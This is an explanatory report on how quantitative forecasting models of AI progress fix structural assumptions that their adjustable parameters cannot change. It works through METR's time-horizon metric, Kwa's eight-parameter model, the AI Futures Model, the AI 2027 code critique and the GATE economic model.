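# Hidden structural assumptions in adjustable models of AI progress and risk

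## What adjustable parameters leave fixed

Researchers often build quantitative models to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These models use equations or a chain of probabilities to turn assumptions about the present into a date or a percentage. Several researchers publish their models as interactive web pages, so readers can change a number they disagree with and see how the result changes.

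A parameter is a number that the user or the modeller can set, such as a growth rate or a probability. The model's structure is everything that stays the same when those numbers change. It includes the choice of variables, the equations that combine them, and the endpoint, which is the event or threshold whose date or probability the model estimates.

GATE is an economic model of AI automation with a public "playground" for changing the parameters. In its guide to the model, the research group Epoch AI calls the outputs conditional forecasts, which depend on assumptions "both in terms of specifications and in terms of parameter values". One specification is that only more physical computation and better algorithms improve AI. A user who thinks something else also matters, such as the supply of good training data, has no obvious place to enter that view.

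Froolow, who has taught people to build models in health economics, describes structure as a model's ontology: the kinds of thing that have to exist inside the model's world before it can answer the question put to it. By his account, the people he taught nearly always concentrated on the simplifying assumptions behind their parameters and very often overlooked the ones behind the structure. That is one teacher's experience, but a review of large-scale energy modelling, *The state of macro-energy systems research*, describes the same imbalance in its own field. Froolow then looked at formal models of AI risk and found many methods for estimating the numbers and only one fully published structure to put them in. (He went on to build a rival, in which catastrophe races against other outcomes.)

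### Two common quantities and seven models

Many AI forecasts start from a measurement called the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, estimated the rest, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each AI they then fitted a curve:

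probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

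The name "time horizon" misleads people about what the figure measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would.

The other common quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and new algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises sixfold.

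Seven models supply most of the examples in what follows.

- The AI 2027 timelines model, published in April 2025 alongside a scenario of the same name, uses time horizons and other benchmark results to estimate when an AI will match the best human programmers at much greater speed and lower cost.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is its successor, and gives dates for a series of milestones from the Automated Coder (AC), the full automation of a leading AI company's coding, to superintelligence.
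- METR's eight-parameter model, which Thomas Kwa set out in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, is a cut-down relative of the AI Futures Model that estimates when AI will do 99% of AI research and development.
- Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) combines investment, effective compute and automation to estimate how long AI will take to get from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.
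- GATE follows a loop in which investment buys computation, computation automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.
- Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra (2020), estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution, and then projects when somebody could afford it.
- Joe Carlsmith's model of existential risk (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six steps that lead to a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070.

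### A toy model with three numbers

All of these are too large to take in at a glance, so it helps to begin with something much smaller:

months to arrival = number of doublings to the threshold × doubling time

Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, that "arrival" means a horizon of 1,024 hours (about six months of full-time work), and that the horizon doubles every six months. Going from 16 to 1,024 hours is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, which would take 36 months.

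The user can change all three numbers. With a doubling time of four months, the answer drops to 24 months. With a threshold of 4,096 hours, it rises to 48 months.

Forecasters do use models this simple. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead in August 2026, contains one with the same structure but a different variable. The model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

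Three assumptions in the toy model stay fixed whatever the user enters. One is that a single quantity measures capability. AIs fail some tasks that people do in moments, and quickly complete others that would take a person a very long time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, concludes from this that human task time cannot explain every improvement in AI. METR's later tests also suggest this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a larger set of tasks, some much longer than before and some more open-ended. Certain capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and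 the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

If research judgment improves more slowly than coding, and arrival requires both, the toy model's date is too early. A user who suspects this can raise the threshold to compensate. That may give a better date, but the threshold then stands in for a missing variable and is no longer a task length that anyone could measure.

The toy model also has a constant doubling time, so the step from 16 to 32 hours takes as long as the step from 512 to 1,024. Equal multiples need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the irregularity is between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, the relation between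 difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line, which mildly supports the toy model. It is unclear whether this pattern continues over the forecast range, which starts at 16 hours, because METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Doublings might get slower along the way, or faster (superexponential growth), but the user can only pick one doubling time for the whole forecast.

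Another fixed assumption is that crossing a threshold means the milestone has been reached. Lifland and colleagues question this in their own earlier method, which used time horizons to mark the Automated Coder milestone. They find it unclear which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. METR gives some reasons for caution. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people, and professionals have context that new hires lack.

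The endpoint also assumes a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. If arrival requires 80% success on 1,024-hour tasks, the toy AI needs 2 to 2.6 more doublings, which delays the date by 12 to 16 months. The user could get the right answer by entering a shorter starting horizon, but would only think to do so after noticing that the 16-hour figure is for 50% success.

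### What a Monte Carlo spread covers

Modellers rarely trust a single value for each parameter, so they usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each parameter a probability distribution over plausible values, draw one value from each distribution at random, run the model, and repeat this many times. This produces a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

If the toy model's threshold ranges from 256 to 4,096 hours (four to eight doublings) and its doubling time ranges from four to eight months, the fastest possible run takes 16 months and the slowest takes 64. This four-year range reflects uncertainty only about the two inputs, because every run multiplies a number of doublings by a doubling time that stays constant throughout the run. No run includes growth slowing partway through, judgment lagging behind coding, or a company waiting a year to deploy an AI it already has.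 Ten thousand more runs would give a smoother distribution over the same range. Wider input ranges would widen the results, perhaps enough to include the true date by luck, but the model would still leave out those possibilities.

The spread reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the right values of the numbers given the model's structure. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right variables, equations and endpoint. Other fields have long distinguished the two. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, guidance for health economists by Briggs, Weinstein and colleagues, treats structural uncertainty as a further level on top of parameter uncertainty. The energy review gives the price of a solar panel as an example of a parameter, and the form of the equation for what consumers want as an example of structure. It adds that modellers often do not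 apply Monte Carlo methods to structural uncertainty. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical guideline writers, suggests instead building models with different structures and comparing their results.

Kwa's eight-parameter model is a good published example because its author lists the fixed choices. Each run draws its inputs independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines on both sides. METR plots 40 of the resulting trajectories, and most reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s. In all 40, AI approaches full automation of research without reaching it, and extra work on one task can never make up for a shortage on another. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, but a reader who rejects them learns little from how widely the trajectories spread.

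When a result is surprising, it can be hard to tell whether a model's parameters or its structure was wrong. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their simulated distributions had put the chance of at least that much speedup by November below 4%. They examined whether they had chosen poor parameter ranges or whether an equation was wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

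### How a structural choice becomes a parameter

The line between parameter and structure depends on which equation one has in front of one, and a modeller can move it. Take the assumption that crossing the threshold is arrival, and add a term for the wait between the two:

months to arrival = number of doublings × doubling time + delay

With a delay of zero, this is the old toy model and the answer is still 36 months, while a delay of nine months raises it to 45. The old structural choice is now one setting of a fourth parameter, so a Monte Carlo simulation that varies the delay accounts for uncertainty about that choice. But the wider equation also makes structural assumptions. For instance, it treats the delay as independent of the doubling time, though a company might well adopt AI faster if the AI were improving faster.

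Published models also differ in which assumptions a user can adjust. Kwa's model combines human labour and computing power with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The AI Futures Model uses a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a parameter sets how easily one input can replace the other. When that parameter is zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. METR reports that the AI Futures Model's median value is −0.15 and that its plausible range includes zero. A user of the AI Futures Model can therefore test Kwa's assumption by setting the parameter to zero, but a user of Kwa's model would have to rewrite an equation to test other values. The AI Futures Model also has a parameter for superexponential growth, which Kwa's model leaves out.

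The CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula also builds in the assumption that the ease of substitution stays constant, however lopsided the mix of labour and computing power becomes. A modeller could relax that too by using a more general formula, with at least one more parameter to estimate. The AI Futures Model already has 33 parameters. Kwa, who had found it very complex, wrote the eight-parameter version partly because larger models can be harder to understand, more prone to overfitting (matching accidents in the data) and more sensitive to modelling assumptions.

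## Writing down a model's structure

Kwa's eight-parameter model is small enough to write out in full. Writing a model out is the surest way to find which assumptions its author has fixed, and it should come before anyone moves a slider.

Writing down a model's structure starts with listing the variables and the equation that produces each one. The list also identifies the exogenous inputs, which come from outside the model and which nothing inside it can change. It includes the caps, and any constants that the modeller typed in without listing them as parameters. If the code is public, the last step is to check that it does what the write-up describes.

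### Kwa's model in full

The model in Kwa's METR note has two equations. One gives the speed at which AI software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The other gives the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the time-horizon curve, but β is a different number from the β in that curve.

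| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency: how far better algorithms multiply the value of computation | First equation (S′ is its rate of change) |
| f | Fraction of research tasks that AI can automate | Second equation |
| L | Human research labour | Exogenous series |
| C | Computing power | Exogenous series |
| α | Returns to labour | Constant within a run |
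| ζ | Returns to computing power | Constant within a run |
| β | How quickly software gets harder to improve | Constant within a run |
| v | Automation velocity: how readily gains in capability become automation | Constant within a run |
| E | Effective compute of an AI that can automate half the tasks (E_hac in Kwa's notation) | Follows from f at the start date |

Automation speeds up research through the term L / (1 − f). People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Kwa also defines the AI labour on each automated task, C × S / f, but leaves it out of the equation, assuming that the slower humans are always the bottleneck (an application of Amdahl's law). The first two factors together are research output, which Kwa calls R.

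Dividing both sides by S makes the last factor easier to interpret. The growth rate of software, S′/S, is then R divided by S^β. If β is zero, a lasting doubling of research output permanently doubles the growth rate. If β is above zero, the same doubling makes the growth rate jump and then fall back, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

In the second equation, C × S is effective compute. As it rises, f climbs an S-curve, passes one half when effective compute reaches E, and gets ever closer to one. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v). (Kwa's explanation of v attributes this increase to S alone, but the equation contains C × S, so growth in computing power covers part of it.)

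Kwa fills in the equations with eight assumptions, and describes them as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around:

- S is growing fivefold a year in January 2026.
- 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2.
- f is between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means AI is speeding up research labour by a factor of 1.33 to 2.
- Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ), is between 0.12 and 0.35.
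- The total returns, α + ζ, are between 0.8 and 1.
- β is between 0.3 and 1.
- L doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.
- C grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029. Between 2030 and 2058 its yearly growth falls steadily from 2-fold to 1.25-fold.

Only five of the eight have ranges. The growth rate of S is a single number, and the last two are exogenous time series. Kwa writes that every parameter follows a triangular distribution, but it's hard to see how that applies to a single number or a fixed series. Checking the published notebook would settle this. If the code follows the list, the spread of METR's 40 trajectories doesn't reflect any uncertainty about hiring or the supply of chips. The wording also doesn't specify how fast computing power grows during 2029, between the end of one rule and the start of the next.

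E is not on the list because the second equation fixes it once the user has chosen v and the value of f in January 2026. If that value is 0.5, E equals the effective compute in January 2026. If it is 0.25 and 1/v is 2.1, E is about ten times that amount.

### One year of the model by hand

With the five ranged parameters at the middle of their ranges, AI starts 2026 able to do 37.5% of research tasks. During the year, computing power grows 2.6-fold, which multiplies research output by 1.93 (2.6^ζ, with ζ about 0.69). Staff numbers double, which multiplies output by 1.16 (2^α, with α about 0.21). Automation rises to about 59%, which puts roughly one and a half times as many people on each remaining task and multiplies output by another 1.09.

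Altogether, research output rises about 2.4-fold. Software efficiency rises about 4.6-fold over the same year, which makes further proportional gains 2.7 times as hard when β is 0.65. Its growth therefore slows a little, from fivefold a year to about 4.3-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, nearly all of the rise in research output in that first year comes from the two external series that Kwa fed into the model. Automation, which the model is meant to study, contributes about a tenth. Its share grows later, especially once hiring slows in 2029, but anyone who disputes the near-term forecast should probably start with the compute series.

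By the same arithmetic, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about a two-billion-fold increase if it is 4.2. In METR's sensitivity analysis, raising 1/v or β delays the result most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Even so, the median date moves into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034.

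The model also has a few caps and built-in constants. The logistic function caps automation by keeping f below one. S applies equally to training and running AI systems, since Kwa assumes that both get more efficient at the same rate. The same C powers research in the first equation and sets the AI's capability in the second, so a company in this model can't shift computing power from training to experiments. Kwa cuts off each trajectory at 99.9999% automation to keep the calculation numerically stable. The cutoff is harmless here, because a run has to pass 99% first, but it would hinder anyone using the model to study what happens afterwards.

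Kwa's main result is a median date for more than 99% automation of AI research and development, which the note's introduction puts in late 2032 and its observations put in mid-2032. The 2035 figures for the gain in software efficiency are also inconsistent, with a range of 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold in one place and 1,000-fold to 100-million-fold in another. Kwa wrote the model up in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact dates, and a gap of a few months is small beside the other uncertainties. But a reader checking whether a changed assumption moves the median by three months needs to know which median to start from.

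### An outline of the AI Futures Model

The full equations of the AI Futures Model would take many pages, but an outline is enough to compare it with Kwa's. The AI Futures Project described three stages when it announced the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI takes over coding. In the second, AI catches up in research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. This stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the top human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself, reaches the superintelligence milestone and moves past it on most fast paths, then levels off at the limits of intelligence.

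The stages are parts of one continuous calculation, and the formulas are the same throughout. Effective compute determines how much of the coding an AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much each one contributes. The product of these two quantities improves software efficiency. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives a higher level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

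The second stage starts with the effective compute reached in the first, a much faster coding workforce, and whatever research taste the AI has by then. If the AI's taste is already good relative to its coding, the second stage is short. The extra coders help less if the company has too little computing power for experiments.

The third stage starts with AI research taste at the top human level. The outcome then depends largely on whether taste improves fast enough, as effective compute rises, to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes less time than the one before, even with no further gains in coding or computing power. This happens in 38% of the simulations that use the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. In the rest, the company relies more on growth in its computing power, and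 in some runs progress peters out until the company gets more.

The modellers use METR's time horizon at only one point in this loop, extrapolating it to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. In August 2026 they added two other ways of setting that requirement, based on coding uplift and on AI companies' revenue, and began to simulate the training run that puts new algorithms to use. An inventory of this model therefore needs a date. The table compares the December 2025 version with Kwa's model, using mainly the list of differences in Kwa's note.

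| | Kwa's model (February 2026) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 33 |
| Main evidence on capability | Growth of software efficiency, entered directly | Time horizon, extrapolated to the Automated Coder |
| Ceiling on automation | Approaches 100% of research tasks and never gets there | Curve for coding tasks levels off above 100% (105% by default), so AI does reach full automation |
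| Speed of automated tasks | Never hold up the remaining work | Somewhat faster than human coding at first, then faster still |
| Substitution between tasks | None | Slight |
| Labour and computing power | Cobb–Douglas | CES, with the two as slight complements |
| Faster-than-exponential growth in capability | Impossible unless the inputs grow that way | Possible until the Automated Coder arrives |
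| Research taste | No separate variable | Separate variable, with about six more parameters |
| Furthest point forecast | Near-full automation of AI research | Superintelligence and beyond |

According to METR, Kwa's choice brings the date forward only in the Cobb–Douglas row. But his choice in the row on automated tasks seems to do so too. Research should go faster if AI does every automated task so quickly that it never causes a delay than in a model where AI coders start out only somewhat faster than people.

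The two models differ most in the research taste row. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores the later kind. This simplification is reasonable for forecasting a date in the early 2030s, but it means the model lacks the variable that drives the AI Futures Model's second and third stages. No setting of Kwa's eight parameters can reproduce those stages, so Kwa offers the model as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff.

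### When the code differs from the write-up

Both of these models have published equations, but their predecessor, the AI 2027 timelines model, came with almost none. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) described it in words and tables in *Timelines Forecast* and released about 300 lines of code. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out the equations from the code and wrote a long, mostly hostile review, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

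One of its findings concerns "benchmarks and gaps", the method the forecasters preferred. The method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built and scored against human experts. The forecasters first estimate when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench by scoring 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. They then list the abilities this AI would still lack, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. They estimate how many months each gap will take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, add these up, and shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. In Lifland's version, the gaps total about 42 months before that adjustment.

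To estimate the saturation date, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores so far, setting its ceiling at around 2.0 by judgement. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Anyone reading this part of the write-up would naturally assume that the simulation used that date.

titotal found that the code had no function that used the RE-Bench data. Each forecaster instead typed in a range for the saturation date. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The RE-Bench curve's 80% range, as titotal read it off the graph, was early 2026 to early 2027. According to the write-up, that range reflected only doubt about the ceiling and was not meant as a statement of belief.

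titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, partly because the saturation date was missing from the summary table of parameters. That went too far. The ranges were in a table of their own, just below the curve, and titotal later added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood". But titotal stood by the rest of the complaint, which was that the text still implied that the curve's output fed the model.

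The forecasters replied that the text beneath the ranges gave a reason for departing from the curve, namely that METR had reported no new record scores in the first quarter of 2025. They pointed out that two forecasters could hardly have got different dates from a single curve, and defended using judgement because Lifland thought the curve allowed for too little uncertainty. But they accepted that the write-up had been unclear, and added a sentence saying that the curve had informed the ranges without determining them. They also more or less agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose. They had included it partly because of time pressure, and the AI Futures Model doesn't have it.

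The forecasters are right that an attentive reader could have spotted the two sets of dates, but that reader would still have needed the code to learn that the curve affected the calculation only by informing the forecasters' judgment. Checking the typed-in dates therefore means examining the forecasters' reasoning, whereas a date calculated from the curve could be wrong because of poor data or the curve's shape. Better RE-Bench data would not change a typed-in date until somebody entered a new range. In Lifland's forecast, using typed-in dates mainly affected the late end of the range, which moved from early 2027 to January 2031. The simulation adds the gaps to the saturation date, so most of that delay carries through to the final answer.

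A second mismatch was an outright bug, and its effect is easier to measure. The model has a multiplier for how much AI speeds up progress, which rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 (in Lifland's version) when AI becomes a superhuman coder. The forecasters meant to subtract one from both numbers, interpolate exponentially between the results, and add the one back. Halfway along, this gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

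The code left out the subtraction and addition, and so gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The simulated AI therefore sped up research far too much and far too early. In a note they added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this shifted their median date by about nine months.

Leaving out the equations also hid an assumption from the forecasters themselves. The old model assumed that software never gets harder to improve (β = 0 in Kwa's notation), so if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The team acknowledges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that they hadn't realised they were assuming this. They corrected it in the new model, and also made AI's early contribution to research smaller for other reasons, including the bug. With Lifland's median parameters, these changes together delayed the superhuman coder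 by about two years, out of a total shift of about five. If the old write-up had included an equation like S′ = R × S, somebody would probably have asked why it left out diminishing returns.

### An inventory form

The form below works for any model in this report and for most others with a write-up. If a model has no public code, the row on data and results will be partly blank, which is also worth recording.

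| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | The date of the write-up and the date of the code |
| Output | The event, its threshold, and the statistic (median, mean or most likely year) |
| Variables | Every quantity that changes during a run |
| Equations | One for each variable, in symbols, even if the write-up has only words |
| Exogenous inputs | Each series from outside, and the years in which its growth changes |
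| Parameters | The range or single value of each, and whether it comes from data or judgement |
| Starting point | What the model has to match on its first day, and which constants follow from that |
| Caps and constants | Ceilings, cut-offs, switches, and numbers that appear only in the code |
| Data and results | For each dataset or fitted curve, the line of code that uses it, or "none" |
| Mismatches | Where text, equations and code disagree, and how far a correction moves the result |

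## Finding what the model leaves out

An inventory lists only what a model contains. But a model with no variable for training data still depends on an assumption about it, because the forecast is right only if the supply of data behaves in a certain way. The next step is to identify that assumption and determine whether it makes the forecast too early or too late.

Suppose, for illustration, that research output really depends on labour, computing power and data:

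R = L^α × C^ζ × D^δ

D is the supply of data and δ sets how much it matters. A modeller who leaves D out has made one of three assumptions about it, often without noticing:

- Data is constant. It matters, but there will be as much of it in 2030 as there is now. D^δ is then a fixed number, which disappears into whatever constant makes the model match today's rate of progress.
- Data grows in proportion to something the model does contain. If it grows in step with software efficiency S, then D^δ behaves like S^δ, and its effect gets mixed up with the exponent on S.
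- Data never binds. There is always enough, so more of it wouldn't help.

Assuming that D is constant and assuming that D never binds lead to the same equation, so a reader can't tell from the equation which one the modeller assumed. But the two assumptions cause different errors. If a helpful quantity is held constant in the model but actually grows, the forecast is too late, and if it shrinks, the forecast is too early. If a constraint that was assumed never to bind does bind, the forecast can only be too early. If one quantity is assumed to be proportional to another, the error depends on whether it grows faster or slower than the other.

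This gives a procedure for any model:

1. List what the real process needs, using some source other than the model. For AI research, Epoch AI has published a taxonomy of six categories and over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AIs automate it.
2. For each item without a variable, find the equation it would enter. Write down whether the model holds it constant, ties it to another quantity or assumes that it never binds.
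3. Write down what the item will probably do over the forecast period, and so which way the omission moves the result.
4. Estimate the size of the effect, ideally by adding a crude version of the variable and running the model again.

Even a long list will miss things. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns of bottlenecks that nobody has recognised because they are not currently blocking progress.

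### Five years between two models

Modellers seldom measure how much an omission changed their results. The AI Futures Project did so when it compared its new model with the AI 2027 model, using Lifland's median parameters and the simpler of the two AI 2027 methods, which extrapolates time horizons. The predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

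| Change | Delay | What the old model had |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Mostly faster growth in time horizons |
| Weaker effect of early automation | About 2 years | Software that never gets harder to improve, and a large speedup from early AIs |
| Slower growth in inputs | About 1 year | Faster growth in the leading company's computing power and staff |
| Experiment compute | About 1 year | Labour as the only input to software progress |

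Only about one of the five years comes from better values for ordinary parameters. Another comes from the exogenous series for computing power and staff. The other three come from the equations and the code, including a bug in how the old model interpolated AI's speedup.

The old model, for example, assumed that experiment compute would never limit research. Extra AI labour sped up research in that model even if the company had no additional chips to test ideas on.

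The old model, by contrast, held the difficulty of improving software constant, and the forecasters hadn't noticed they were assuming this. The assumption is easy to miss because leaving difficulty out of an equation looks like a simplification rather than a strong claim. But the effect can be very large. Suppose that in Kwa's equation, software efficiency would start out growing fivefold a year without AI's help, and that AI permanently doubles an otherwise fixed research output. If β is zero, meaning that difficulty stays constant, software efficiency after three years is 15,625 times its starting level with AI's help and 125 times without it, a 125-fold difference. If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, it is about 21 times its starting level with AI's help and 9 times without it, a difference of only 2.4-fold.

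The breakdown is approximate and probably depends on the order in which the forecasters made the changes, because slower growth in computing power causes a longer delay in a model where experiments need computing power. The five-year total comes from the version of the old model with superexponential growth in time horizons. The version with exponential growth gave September 2028, which reduces the total to 3.25 years.

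An omission can distort the spread of results as well as the median. The AI 2027 takeoff model held the company's computing power constant after the superhuman coder arrived. If AI's own improvements were too weak to sustain the pace of progress, nothing else in the model could sustain it, so the model tended to produce either very fast or very slow takeoffs. The new model lets computing power keep growing and gives both extremes less probability.

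### GATE and its reviewers

GATE covers the whole economy, so it has to leave out far more. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules. In the AI development module, investment pays for chips, factories, data centres, and research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these produce effective compute. The automation module splits the effective compute between training, which determines which tasks AI can do, and running the trained systems, which determines how many "digital workers" do them. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers with people, capital and natural resources to produce output, some of which is then invested in AI development.

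An imaginary "social planner" chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner has perfect foresight and can spend heavily on AI years before it pays off.

The add-ons relax some of these assumptions. With investor uncertainty switched on, the planner doesn't know in advance how much computation automation will take, and learns from what happens. The R&D externalities add-on makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spill over to others, so it invests too little in it. Labour reallocation lets the user choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. The Epoch AI guide to the playground lists all three as add-ons, while the paper lists two and places labour reallocation inside the automation module. With all three, Epoch lets the user switch on something the model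 otherwise omits, much like the delay term in the toy model.

None of the three switches affects the premise that only physical computation and better algorithms make AI more capable. Epoch openly acknowledges this and many other omissions. The table sorts some of them using the procedure above.

| Missing from GATE | Value it has anyway | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and quality of data | Never binds | Automation too early |
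| Progress in technologies other than AI | Held constant | Growth too slow |
| Robots and other equipment that AI needs for physical work | Never binds | Investment and growth too high |
| New kinds of task | List of tasks held constant | Full automation too early |
| People choosing more leisure as they get richer | Held constant | Unclear |

These effects can be large enough to see in a model's results. With GATE's default settings, 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes into AI development. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, calls this unrealistic and cites it as an example of what the model's limitations lead to.

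Epoch AI also published two outside reviews. In one, the economist Ben Golub praised the model highly and recommended publication. He particularly liked its distinction between better hardware, which helps only newly installed machines, and better software, which helps all of them. His main criticism was that a single constant sets how far people and AI complement each other. In practice, an AI that starts by doing routine work for an expert may end up managing or replacing that expert, and he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the relationship changed in this way.

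Golub also noticed that GATE can represent benefits that AI developers don't capture, but not harms that fall on others, such as loss of control of weapons or political instability. With those harms included, it is no longer obvious that society invests too little in AI research. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, and wanted a fuller discussion of the consequences of leaving out new tasks.

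Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was much more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says it was unclear to him how GATE handles what he considers the most important questions about takeoff:

- how returns to software research fall as software approaches its limits
- how AIs become better researchers as developers train them with more computation
- whether AIs could greatly speed up the building of chip factories.

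He also found nothing on the share of computing power that goes to experiments. As far as he could tell, GATE made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

Greenblatt tried to make the model reproduce his own view by changing its parameters, and tentatively concluded that he couldn't. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper and had trouble with the website, so the model may include some of what he thought was missing. Any reader can try the same test. If they can't reproduce their view this way, it probably differs from the model in structure, and the next step is to ask which missing quantity they were relying on.

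Correcting the omissions raised in the two reviews would mostly have opposite effects. Addressing Greenblatt's complaints would mainly make takeoff faster, while accounting for new tasks and uncounted harms would tend to slow automation or justify slowing it. A long list of omissions is therefore not by itself a reason to move a forecast date earlier or later.

### Corrections by judgement

The AI Futures forecasters account for several omissions by adjusting their model's results afterwards. For example, the model ties progress in data to progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modeling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data can't fill the gap. He also allows for mistakes nobody has found yet. In December 2025, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of these considerations.

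Lifland moves the date of a later milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), earlier. TED-AI matches or beats the best human experts on nearly every kind of mental work. The model lets AI speed up software research but not chip design, chip production or the rest of the economy, so Lifland thinks its takeoff is too slow. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier. His corrections therefore bring the two milestones about three years closer together, as much as all the changes to equations and code added in the comparison with AI 2027.

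Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, wrote his corrections as rules in the AI Futures Project update of August 2026. To allow for hardware automation, he gives each simulation a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. On its own, this rule halves the share of takeoffs longer than five years. To allow for unknown serial delays, meaning steps that must happen in sequence however much labour is available, he gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff.

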